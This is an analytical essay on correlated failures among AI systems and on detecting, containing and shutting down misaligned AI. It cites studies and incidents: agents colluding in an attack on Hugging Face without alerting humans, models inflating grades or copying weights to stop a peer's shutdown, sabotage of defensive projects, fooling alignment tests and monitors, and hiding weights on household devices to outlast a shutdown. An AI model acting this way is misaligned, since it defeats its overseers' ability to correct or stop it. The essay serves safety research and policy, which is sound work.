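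Suppose five companies each build a powerful AI, and each AI has a 30 percent chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, all five are misaligned in only 0.3⁵ = 0.24 percent of cases, so people almost always have at least one trustworthy AI. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all five companies use, misaligns all the AIs in 20 percent of cases. Each AI's overall risk is still 30 percent if it has an independent 12.5 percent chance of being misaligned in the remaining cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). But all five are now misaligned about 20 percent of the time, more than 80 times as often, and adding more companies would not bring that below 20 percent.

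| Outcome | Independent risks | Shared cause in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All five AIs are misaligned | 0.24% | 20% |
| At least three are misaligned | 16% | 21% |
| None is misaligned | 17% | 41% |

The bottom row shows that a shared cause can also help, so having different AIs isn't always an advantage. If a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe whatever the others did, people would need all five to be trustworthy, and that is more than twice as likely when the risks are correlated. Having different AIs matters most to people who, like Buterin, hope that one good AI can protect them from a bad one. It matters less to people who can't tell which AIs are good and follow the majority, because the majority is wrong fairly often whether or not the risks are correlated.

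### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Researchers can't easily measure whether AIs share hidden aims, but they can measure shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

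Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for a balance of power, because the AIs that affect it most might also be the most alike.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a comparison with random guessing can overstate how closely models' failures are linked. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across ten sets of questions, the 38 models they tested still failed together more often than chance would explain.

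Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to identify models that fail differently. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses, as in a zip file. If two responses compressed together take up little more space than one alone, they share a lot of structure. After correcting for the mix of characters in the text, they found that the excess of shared failures over chance was about half as large for the pairs of models that differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the responses hardly predicted shared failures. The relationship with structure was modest, but someone choosing one AI to check another might do better to compare the structure of their writing than what they say.

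*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that how much excess agreement researchers find depends on how they define independence and which models and questions they compare, so no single number describes how alike AI systems are.

A second AI can still be useful when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each version on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet when three versions voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios made no errors.

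*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a broader test by Nogueira and others, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

The missile experiment repeated one from 1986 in which 27 human programmers also made overlapping mistakes, so the problem is not limited to AI. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions. But the test used random inputs, which rarely trigger a shared failure, and an adaptive attacker would search for inputs that do.

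Shared errors could also affect warnings of an attack. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would. A government that consulted three AIs about a possible attack might therefore overestimate how much the second and third added.

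The likely causes of such similarity also apply beyond exam questions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods, including training on human feedback. Alignment techniques may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how much the failures of seven alignment techniques overlap, comparing them across seven ways they can fail.

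These experiments are good evidence that separate companies don't produce independent systems. But getting a chemistry question wrong is not misalignment, and the experiments don't show how often a shared cause would give those systems harmful aims, so the 20 percent in the example remains an assumption.

### Would misaligned AIs cooperate or betray one another?

Even AIs with different flaws might collude against the interests of the people they work for. Finnveden argued in the same discussion that if there were several misaligned superintelligent AIs and no trustworthy one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains.

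The commenter GideonF objected that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans. If three AIs split the world's future resources equally, each would get a third, but humans could offer one of them 80 percent to defeat the other two.

Whether this would tempt the AI depends on how much it trusts humans and the other AIs. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other AIs would honor an equal three-way split. Its expected share would then be 30 percent of all resources. If both plans were equally likely to work, it would prefer the human offer as long as it thought humans were at least 38 percent likely to keep their promise. If humans offered only 20 percent, it would refuse even if it trusted them completely.

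Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that no such deal could be real. Humans could not check whether a superintelligent AI intended to keep its word, or force it to, so it would betray them once it no longer needed them. They might ask it for tools to verify or enforce the deal, but Ruthenis expected it to sabotage them.

This is a strong argument against a wartime alliance with an AI, because the AI would probably hold most of the weapons when the war ended. It is weaker if humans want only information. Davidson pointed out that a single AI could report all the others. If it revealed where another AI had hidden a copy of its weights, investigators could check without needing to trust the informer.

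Davidson also thought humans had an advantage in making deals because they can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs plotting to seize power would have reason to doubt one another's promises, since they would all be planning to lie and break the law. Revolutionaries often turn on each other once they have undermined the rule of law. If an AI valued extra resources less the more it had, a modest amount might satisfy it, and a few people could offer that without the rest of humanity agreeing.

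Finnveden answered that the AIs would not need to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He supported offering deals to AIs but thought humans would probably not offer large shares of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not. The argument for betrayal therefore looks stronger for moderately capable AIs than for superintelligent ones, and stronger if somebody has worked out in advance what to offer and how to pay it.

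Copies of one AI may find cooperation easier still. Wei Dai has argued that they could greatly reduce the costs of coordination in an economy. People who want different things have to negotiate contracts and supervise one another, but copies with the same goal would have less need to. An AI and its copies could therefore profitably take over much larger parts of the economy than one company runs today. This also makes the number of suppliers a poor guide to how many independent AIs a defender has. A city might hire three companies to guard its power grid, hospitals and banks, but all three might use the same model.

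Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can readily avoid collusion among AI systems that only answer questions, even superintelligent ones, and can therefore use them for work on AI safety. His case depends on using diverse systems with narrow tasks, so that a plot would fail if any of them exposed it. For example, one AI could design an air filter, an AI with different training could look for faults in the design, and another could compare both sets of claims with laboratory results.

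Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 20 AIs, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. With two AIs, that chance is 81 percent. But if the 20 AIs are so alike that they all make the same decision, the chance is 90 percent, higher than with two independent AIs. Correlated decisions therefore weaken Drexler's safeguard too. His approach also works better for research, which people can divide into separate questions, than for guarding a network, where an AI must work all day and needs memory and permission to act.

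### What have AIs done when they had the chance to cooperate?

The largest example so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents shared discoveries freely even though each had its own task to complete, and that some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help what they called the collective. Many of the volunteers thought they had little chance of passing their own task anyway, so they had less to lose.

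Like human conspirators, the agents also needed to know whom to believe. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. But their cooperation was far from perfect. Some ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

The agents did restrain each other once. An agent with access to someone's email account asked the group whether to write to a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. So AIs can check one another even during an attack, but the same agents went on breaking into Hugging Face.

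None of the 1,200 agents told a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. If each agent had independently had a 1 percent chance of telling someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1 percent or their decisions were far from independent. In both cases, adding more agents of this kind would be a poor way to get a warning.

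Developers might be able to improve this fairly easily, though, by giving their agents a reporting channel and instructions to use it. Some of the agents that considered reporting the attack saw no way to reach a person, and others thought reporting was not their task. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have helped each other partly out of a trained habit that was wrong for this situation.

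Other experiments test whether a model will protect another model from its own operators. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, studied eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one scenario, a model graded another AI's work, and the company would shut that AI down if it scored too low. The researchers had designed the work to fail, so an honest grade meant a shutdown. In other scenarios, the model could switch off the shutdown mechanism or copy the other AI's weights to a safe server.

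All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, for example by inflating its grade or moving its weights, though nobody had told them to. They were told only how it had behaved toward them in the past, in a record that rated the relationship as good, mixed or bad. They protected it more often when the relationship had been good, and the highest rate was 99 percent. This is closer to evidence of correlated misalignment than shared exam errors are, because models from different companies departed from their instructions in the same way.

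*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that they were more protective of AIs with a good record. Rates of protection for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected the other AI more often and GPT-5.2 did so less often.

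The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so they don't seem to have been siding with AIs against people. They may have been copying the way people cover for a colleague. That is mildly reassuring about collusion in a takeover, but it doesn't make such a model a good guard, because it would still hide a colleague's failures from its employer.

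### Could an AI neglect the defenses that would stop it?

A misaligned AI could weaken a defense without joining an attack. Buterin hoped that AI would quickly supply filters, sensors and vaccines. Demski objected that if one of those technologies would block a takeover, the AIs asked to develop it might produce a poor version or none at all.

Kokotajlo thought an AI could run and publicize many impressive defensive projects while leaving out only those that would stop it. People disagree about which projects matter most, so a few omissions would not give it away. He compared this with OpenAI, which he thought should be developing and lobbying for ways to limit its own power. OpenAI could do little of this and still not cause alarm, because there is no consensus that it should do more.

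Davidson proposed a test for sabotage in which employees would ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much effort and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

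The test would detect many deliberate omissions more reliably than a few. Suppose the experts identify ten crucial projects, and an honest AI has a 20 percent chance of overlooking each one. It would overlook at least three about 32 percent of the time, so a saboteur that left out only three would not look suspicious. An honest AI would overlook six or more only 0.6 percent of the time. Employees could improve the test by repeating it with other AIs and checking whether the same projects are always missing, but correlated AIs might all omit the same ones.

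Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could persuade enough of their colleagues to act. Finnveden thought this depended on how many people were suspicious, since a few nonprofits can't do much to change OpenAI, but the government and most of civil society together could. Kokotajlo agreed in the case of a company where all the staff distrust the AI and want the defenses, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust the AI and worry instead about competitors, terrorists and China. The test therefore works only if someone in authority wants to know the answer.

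Sabotage is also harder in some fields than in others. Engineers can measure how many particles an air filter removes, and a small program can check a mathematical proof, no matter who designed the filter or wrote the proof. Ruthenis expected a superintelligent AI to get around even proof checking, by exploiting bugs in the checker or misleading people about what they had proved. Misleading people seems the greater danger, because they can inspect a small checker thoroughly but may still use it to check a proof of the wrong claim. Work that takes years to test, such as research on how to align the next AI, leaves much more room for sabotage.

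### Can people tell whether a defending AI is loyal?

Eli Lifland argued in the same discussion that learning to evaluate an AI's alignment matters more than being able to build an aligned AI of human-level ability. A misaligned AI would have to keep people from discovering a reliable method of evaluation. He thought a superintelligent AI could probably do this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than people.

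Tests that an AI can fool only partly reduce the risk. Suppose 30 percent of defending AIs are misaligned, and a test passes every loyal AI but also 40 percent of the misaligned ones. Among the AIs that pass, about 15 percent are misaligned. A second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce this share to about 6 percent, but if the same AIs can fool both tests, the share stays at about 15 percent. A second test therefore helps most if it works differently from the first, for example by examining the model's internal workings instead of its behavior.

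Using one AI to assess another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They accepted wrong answers that they would have given too, and marked down better models for correct answers to questions they had got wrong. An AI may therefore miss a flaw it shares with the AI it is checking, and a weaker AI may not recognize a stronger one's good work.

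Messages between AIs can also mislead a judge, because agents might discuss a plot and never carry it out, or collude without discussing it. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for detecting collusion among agents that share tasks, compares an AI judge's assessment of the agents' messages with measures of their actions.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it already is to avoid relying on an AI that may not be loyal. Wijk and colleagues had too little time to read roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and it made errors that they didn't notice for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

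## What would defenses against a misaligned AI need in addition, and does diffusion hinder them?

People can't be sure that a defending AI is loyal, so they also need their own ways to stop a misaligned AI. Hardening doesn't provide these, because if air filters stop a plague that an AI released, the AI is still running and can try something else. Defenses against misaligned AI would also have to detect that an AI is out of control, contain it by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on, remove every copy, and help society recover.

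### Noticing the AI and agreeing to act

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection depends mainly on AI companies testing and monitoring their own models. Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that when OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Pausing by default makes sense because an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a missed attack.

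Monitoring still misses many attacks. Scribner describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks in every run, 12 in only some runs and 20 in none, so repeated runs would help only with the 12.

Governments might not get involved until an attack was under way. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised the US president during a massive cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's computers. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese operation might retaliate against China while the AI kept spreading.

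The players also thought the United States lacked backup systems for critical infrastructure, a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, and the means to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly. Because each run lasted only two hours, the exercise is weak evidence of how a real government would behave, though it is better evidence of what its officials would find missing.

Even with good information, leaders might not know when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception. These signs would be hard to use as thresholds on their own, because researchers already see some of them in models that remain under control.

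### What would people have to switch off?

Gruetzemacher asks what people should do once they have detected a misaligned AI. He divides what an AI needs to survive into data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power. An AI operating worldwide would need all five, though it might survive in one region with fewer. He lists them roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people, from least to most, with power last.

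He then sorts responses into three classes by severity. For an AI that deliberately resists, they look like this:

| Class | What people do | Likely harm from the response itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch the AI more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AIs against it | Confined to about one data center |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centers, cut or divide networks, disable robots | Serious economic damage and broken supply chains |
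| 2 | Shut down power and production | Billions of people could lose food, water or medical care |

Officials would move up the classes step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the AI was no longer a threat. (For failures in which no AI is fighting back, he prefers automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset.)

Gruetzemacher suggests using a type of response once the harm from the AI is about as great as the harm the response would do. This rule is reasonable if leaders count the harm they expect, but risky if they wait for the harm to occur. He describes a short period after an escape when a capable AI still depends on a few identifiable computers and hasn't yet made backups. Containment is least disruptive during this period, but there is also the least evidence that it is necessary.

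Class 1 measures also assume that the AI depends on equipment the authorities can reach. If the AI has spread across the world's household devices, the authorities have few good options. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* considers an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer thinks shutting down the whole internet would be particularly difficult.

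### Why remove the AI before restoring service?

Containment can stop an AI from acting while leaving it intact. If people then restore the networks and power, they recreate the conditions in which it escaped.

Suppose an AI has copied itself onto 10,000 devices, and a search during the shutdown cleans 99.9 percent of them, leaving ten copies. If their number doubles every two days once the networks are back, there will be 10,000 again in about 20 days, and people will have endured the shutdown for only that short delay.

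The AI could prepare for the shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news reports that the emergency is ending, the program reassembles the AI and gives it a prompt written before the shutdown. The AI would probably run slowly, but it would know how its first attempt had failed.

Vermeer proposed building an AI to hunt down the rogue one, and Gruetzemacher thinks it would be most useful at this stage. But he expects it would need about as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, which would be dangerous if the hunter were misaligned too. People could avoid relying on it by replacing the affected computers and network equipment, or by leaving some networks off indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would accept the cost unless the damage had been close to existential. A cheaper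 precaution is to restart machines in a restricted "safe mode" and check them before returning them to normal use.

### Could society bear a shutdown?

Gruetzemacher divides resilience into two kinds. The first makes takeover harder. It includes the hardening and physical switches that he and the RAND researchers recommend, and rules for technologies an AI could turn into weapons, such as monitoring the equipment used to engineer organisms.

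The second kind makes society better able to survive its own emergency measures. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work. Medicines and backup power also matter. These preparations would help deter an AI and would also let leaders act on weaker evidence.

Suppose an alarm indicates that an AI is out of control. A shutdown would cost $1 trillion and, if the alarm is real, prevent $10 trillion of damage. The shutdown is then worth ordering if the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being real. If reserves and backups cut the cost of the shutdown to $200 billion, that threshold would fall to 2 percent. This could matter a lot, because Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown but admits that such confidence may not be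 available in time.

He also warns that a recovery could restore the electricity grid and still go badly, for example if it left power concentrated among a few people. He thinks resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. That is probably true of food reserves, but less obviously true of rebuilding robots and power stations so that no software can override their switches. He concedes that it is unclear which organization could manage such a project.

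### How do other plans and existing laws compare?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, focuses on an earlier stage. It distinguishes three degrees of trouble: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people could still contain; and "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. It recommends limiting where companies use an AI, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI that schedules hospital appointments doesn't need access to the drug supply.

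These limits would help against an AI that is already inside, whereas filters and locks mostly wouldn't. But Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to weaken the limits as AI becomes more useful. Society would then need emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. Stix and colleagues recommend such plans but don't work them out in detail, which is roughly where Gruetzemacher's framework begins.

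The RAND report by Somani and colleagues focuses more on organization. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises, whistleblower protections and tracking of computing resources, and suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

What governments have adopted mostly concerns the developers or remains general:

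- California's Senate Bill 53 expects developers to identify, respond to and report losses of control, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess and reduce the risk (Stix and colleagues describe both).
- China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).
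- A US executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to plan for the security of advanced models and for AI-enabled cyber defense, and to create a framework for reviewing models before release, as *AI models are escaping their cages* describes.

None of these measures, as described, gives officials a tested way to shut down an AI that its developer can't stop. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to create such a power, as Scroxton (2026) reported in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Under the bill, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model, and developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop their systems. That requirement would be useful, but an order to a developer accomplishes little if the AI is running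 on somebody else's computers.

The British government rejected a similar idea in September. Members of the House of Lords had asked for emergency shutdown powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*), and the Cabinet Office answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC). This is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, but it overlooks the AIs that British organizations have already given access to their systems. Switching those off could protect a hospital even if the same model kept running abroad.

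Passing a law might not be enough either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Cutting grid power might not work anyway, because in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

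### How does diffusion get in the way?

Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware. But running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

They illustrate the problem with a medium-sized company that licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. The model breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and sends the company false logs. Under the license, the original developer has no control over the adapted model or the machines it runs on, so it can't switch the model off. In this example, ordinary commercial diffusion removes one of the easiest ways to stop the AI, even though nobody has published any weights.

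How much diffusion hinders a shutdown depends on what spreads:

| What spreads | Who could shut down a misaligned copy? |
|---|---|
| Access to a model that stays on its developer's computers | The developer |
| Weights licensed to other companies | The company running the copy, or its data center |
| Published weights | Whoever controls each computer with a copy |
| Computing power, across many countries and small sites | Many owners, some of whom the authorities can't find or compel |

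Even if a billion people used a model in the first row, its developer could still switch it off. Containment becomes harder further down the table because every copy has to be shut down. Suppose the authorities have a 95 percent chance of shutting down each site in time, and the chances are independent. Their chance of shutting down every site is then 86 percent with three sites, but only 8 percent with 50. Even a 99 percent chance at each of the 50 sites would raise this to only about 60 percent.

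Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, which is a further disadvantage of publishing them. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the power to stop an AI and safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British law. The report also says Britain must diffuse AI throughout its economy. These two positions are consistent if diffusion means giving people access to models that somebody can still switch off, but less so if it means publishing the most capable ones. Somani and colleagues say open models also make detection harder, because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

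The conflict is less serious while the most dangerous models run only in large data centers. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by about half a year, so defenders with stronger models might be able to manage a weaker model that escapes. But the ability to contain a given level of capability doesn't last, because next year an open-weight model may be as capable as one that a single company could switch off today.

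Diffusion can also make shutting down a model less disruptive. If a country's hospitals and power companies all depended on one model, its leaders would hesitate to turn it off. If the hospitals and companies used several models, or had simpler ones on their own computers, they could keep working without the leading one. As long as the backups were not misaligned for the same reason, diffusion would then help with the second kind of resilience, though it would also make containment harder.

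Diffusion would conflict less with defense against misaligned AI if hardening worked extremely well. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if defenses could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm, even open-source AI would no longer be an existential risk. People wouldn't need to catch every copy. But the weaker the hardening is, the more defenders need to be able to shut the AI down, and the more it matters that diffusion has made that difficult.

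### Armor the sheep or hunt the wolves?

Buterin sees a danger that a powerful AI could take over any central defense. Keeping computing concentrated so that somebody can switch it off carries the same danger. A central system is an attractive target because it already has the access the AI would want, such as the ability to watch every data center or cut off a country's network.

His preference for armoring the sheep over hunting the wolves is also an answer to people who think that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could protect the world from very destructive technology. He thinks surveillance and enforcement can't work in a world without a dominant power, because each state would see the others' efforts as a threat. The alternative is to make everyone harder to attack, which is slower.

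Kokotajlo would also choose armor where it is feasible, but he thinks people have to hunt some threats, as they hunt murderers.

The comparison with murder makes a better case for hunting down weak rogue AIs than strong ones. Police can usually catch a murderer because they have far more people and equipment. Defenders might have a similar advantage over a small rogue AI on rented computers, but not over the strongest AI in the world. Kokotajlo seems to accept this, since he thinks it may be tolerable for weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones at any given time are not. So for the strongest AI, he relies more on aligning it beforehand than on hunting it down afterwards.

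He also doubts that the defenses would be ready in time. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario in which misaligned AIs that have won the trust of business and political leaders still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the tools that protect people from persuasion. Perhaps nobody could build them until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

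Buterin thinks it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive later, and Kokotajlo agrees that a longer wait would leave more room for defensive technology. Both reject the assumption that the only safe path is to build one dominant AI and ensure it is aligned. Kokotajlo also agrees that hostility to open-source AI is risky. He would prefer that countries govern the development of advanced AI together, which he thinks could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. This would be a single authority only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one. The commenter Noah Weinberger replied that the Security Council's permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto anything they dislike.

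Buterin also favors an international treaty on the most advanced hardware. He notes that the technology for securing hardware against attack would help countries verify each other's compliance. He worries most that militaries would demand exemptions, because he considers them the most likely source of a catastrophe.

### Buterin's liability rules and pause button

Buterin's two stopgaps in *d/acc*, legal liability and a hardware switch, also affect how easily people could contain an AI. He prefers to put liability on users, because they decide what an AI does. A user who may have to pay for damage has a reason to choose tools that regularly respond to human instructions over autonomous agents. Some users are anonymous or have no money, so he also accepts liability for developers and for deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service. Deployer liability works poorly for models that people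 run themselves. He thinks this is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed, but the rule becomes less effective as diffusion succeeds.

Buterin's more unusual proposal is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over. This would give companies a reason to secure their computers against any intruder, which would leave an escaped AI fewer places to run. The incentive is weaker for the largest disasters. If an AI did $1 trillion of damage through the computers of a company worth $10 billion, the company could pay for only 1 percent of it. Liability also doesn't deal with armed forces and others above the law, as Buterin admits.

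The hardware switch is a central control, but he designed it to be hard to capture. The chips stop unless all three international bodies sign, and at least one of the three must have no military ties. An AI that wanted to keep the chips running would have to control all three. If it had an independent 30 percent chance of controlling each one, it would have a 2.7 percent chance of succeeding. But an attacker who wanted to stop the chips would need to control only one, and with the same odds would have a 66 percent chance of succeeding.

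Nobody could exempt a favored user, because one set of signatures covers every chip. This answers Buterin's worry that armed forces would be exempted, but a pause would also switch off the AIs defending people along with the one attacking them, unless the defenders could manage with ordinary computers. A balance of power that depended on the second-strongest AI would lose that AI when it was most needed.

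The switch would take years to become effective, because it would go only into newly made chips. Even if every new chip had the switch and the world's total computing power doubled every year, it would take more than three years for older chips to fall below 10 percent of the total. Only then could a pause cut computing power by at least 90 percent, which is Buterin's goal. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a related proposal for chips that need a license to run. Scribner reports that this plan would require countries with advanced chips to coordinate, and that today's versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering.

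The weekly schedule is also slow compared with recent attacks. An AI that acted just after the bodies signed would have almost seven days before the chips stopped, while OpenAI's agents spent only about four and a half days attacking Hugging Face.

The plan in *d/acc* leaves out laptops and other consumer devices because Buterin doesn't want spy chips or kill switches in people's homes. A pause could therefore cripple an AI that needed large data centers but would not affect one that had spread across household devices. He expects neither liability nor the pause to work for long, since AI that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. He hopes people would use the pause to work on defenses with wartime urgency.

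## What if control is lost without an attack?

Legal liability and a hardware switch help only if somebody sees an AI doing harm and wants to stop it. People could also lose control of AI systems that mostly do what their users ask, even without a criminal or an AI that uses a trusted position to plan a takeover. This could happen over years, as people hand over work and decisions until they can't take them back, or within minutes, if the AI agents of many organizations trigger a chain reaction among themselves.

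### Handing over control one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the slow version in detail, building on similar warnings from earlier researchers. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well both because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because these systems can't run without them. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for much of what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. If AI does all this work, these systems can run without people, and strikes lose their force. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

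Suppose a coffee importer asks an AI to forecast demand. The forecasts are good, so the company lets the AI choose suppliers, then set prices, then decide whom to hire. Rivals that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, and within a few years they copy the importer or close. Students see few jobs in the trade and stop preparing for it. When the last experienced buyers retire, nobody at the company can do their work.

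Other industries go the same way. Wages fall from 60 percent of national income, roughly the American share for the past century, to 20 percent. The government now collects most of its taxes from automated companies, so it has less reason to pay for schools or please voters. The importer's AI finds that automated companies are better customers than coffee drinkers and reassigns its ships and warehouses to serve them. Voters eventually demand that people make the decisions again. The minister replies that this would wipe out most of the government's revenue, and that nobody remembers how to run the ports. Every AI in the story followed its instructions, and each step looked sensible to the person who took it.

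The government could instead tax the automated companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. This problem is serious but perhaps not decisive. Pensioners already live partly on public money and have plenty of political influence, although their countries still need other people's work and taxes.

### Is this already happening?

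There is some evidence for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at finding tumors without AI after three months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, but others found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The last finding fits the coffee story best, because a trade that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts.

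These findings fall far short of showing that a society could become unable to govern itself. Bengio and colleagues call the possibility that such effects add up across society "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to measure it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect, as when rumors of a bank's failure cause a run on the bank. Fear of losing control to AI might therefore provoke resistance, or serious conflict, long before people lost it.

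This is a good reason not to treat the coffee story as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but their reasons for expecting it to fail mostly apply late in the process, when AI can replace strikers and help police prevent protests. Much therefore depends on whether people object while their work still gives them bargaining power.

### Fast accidents among AI agents

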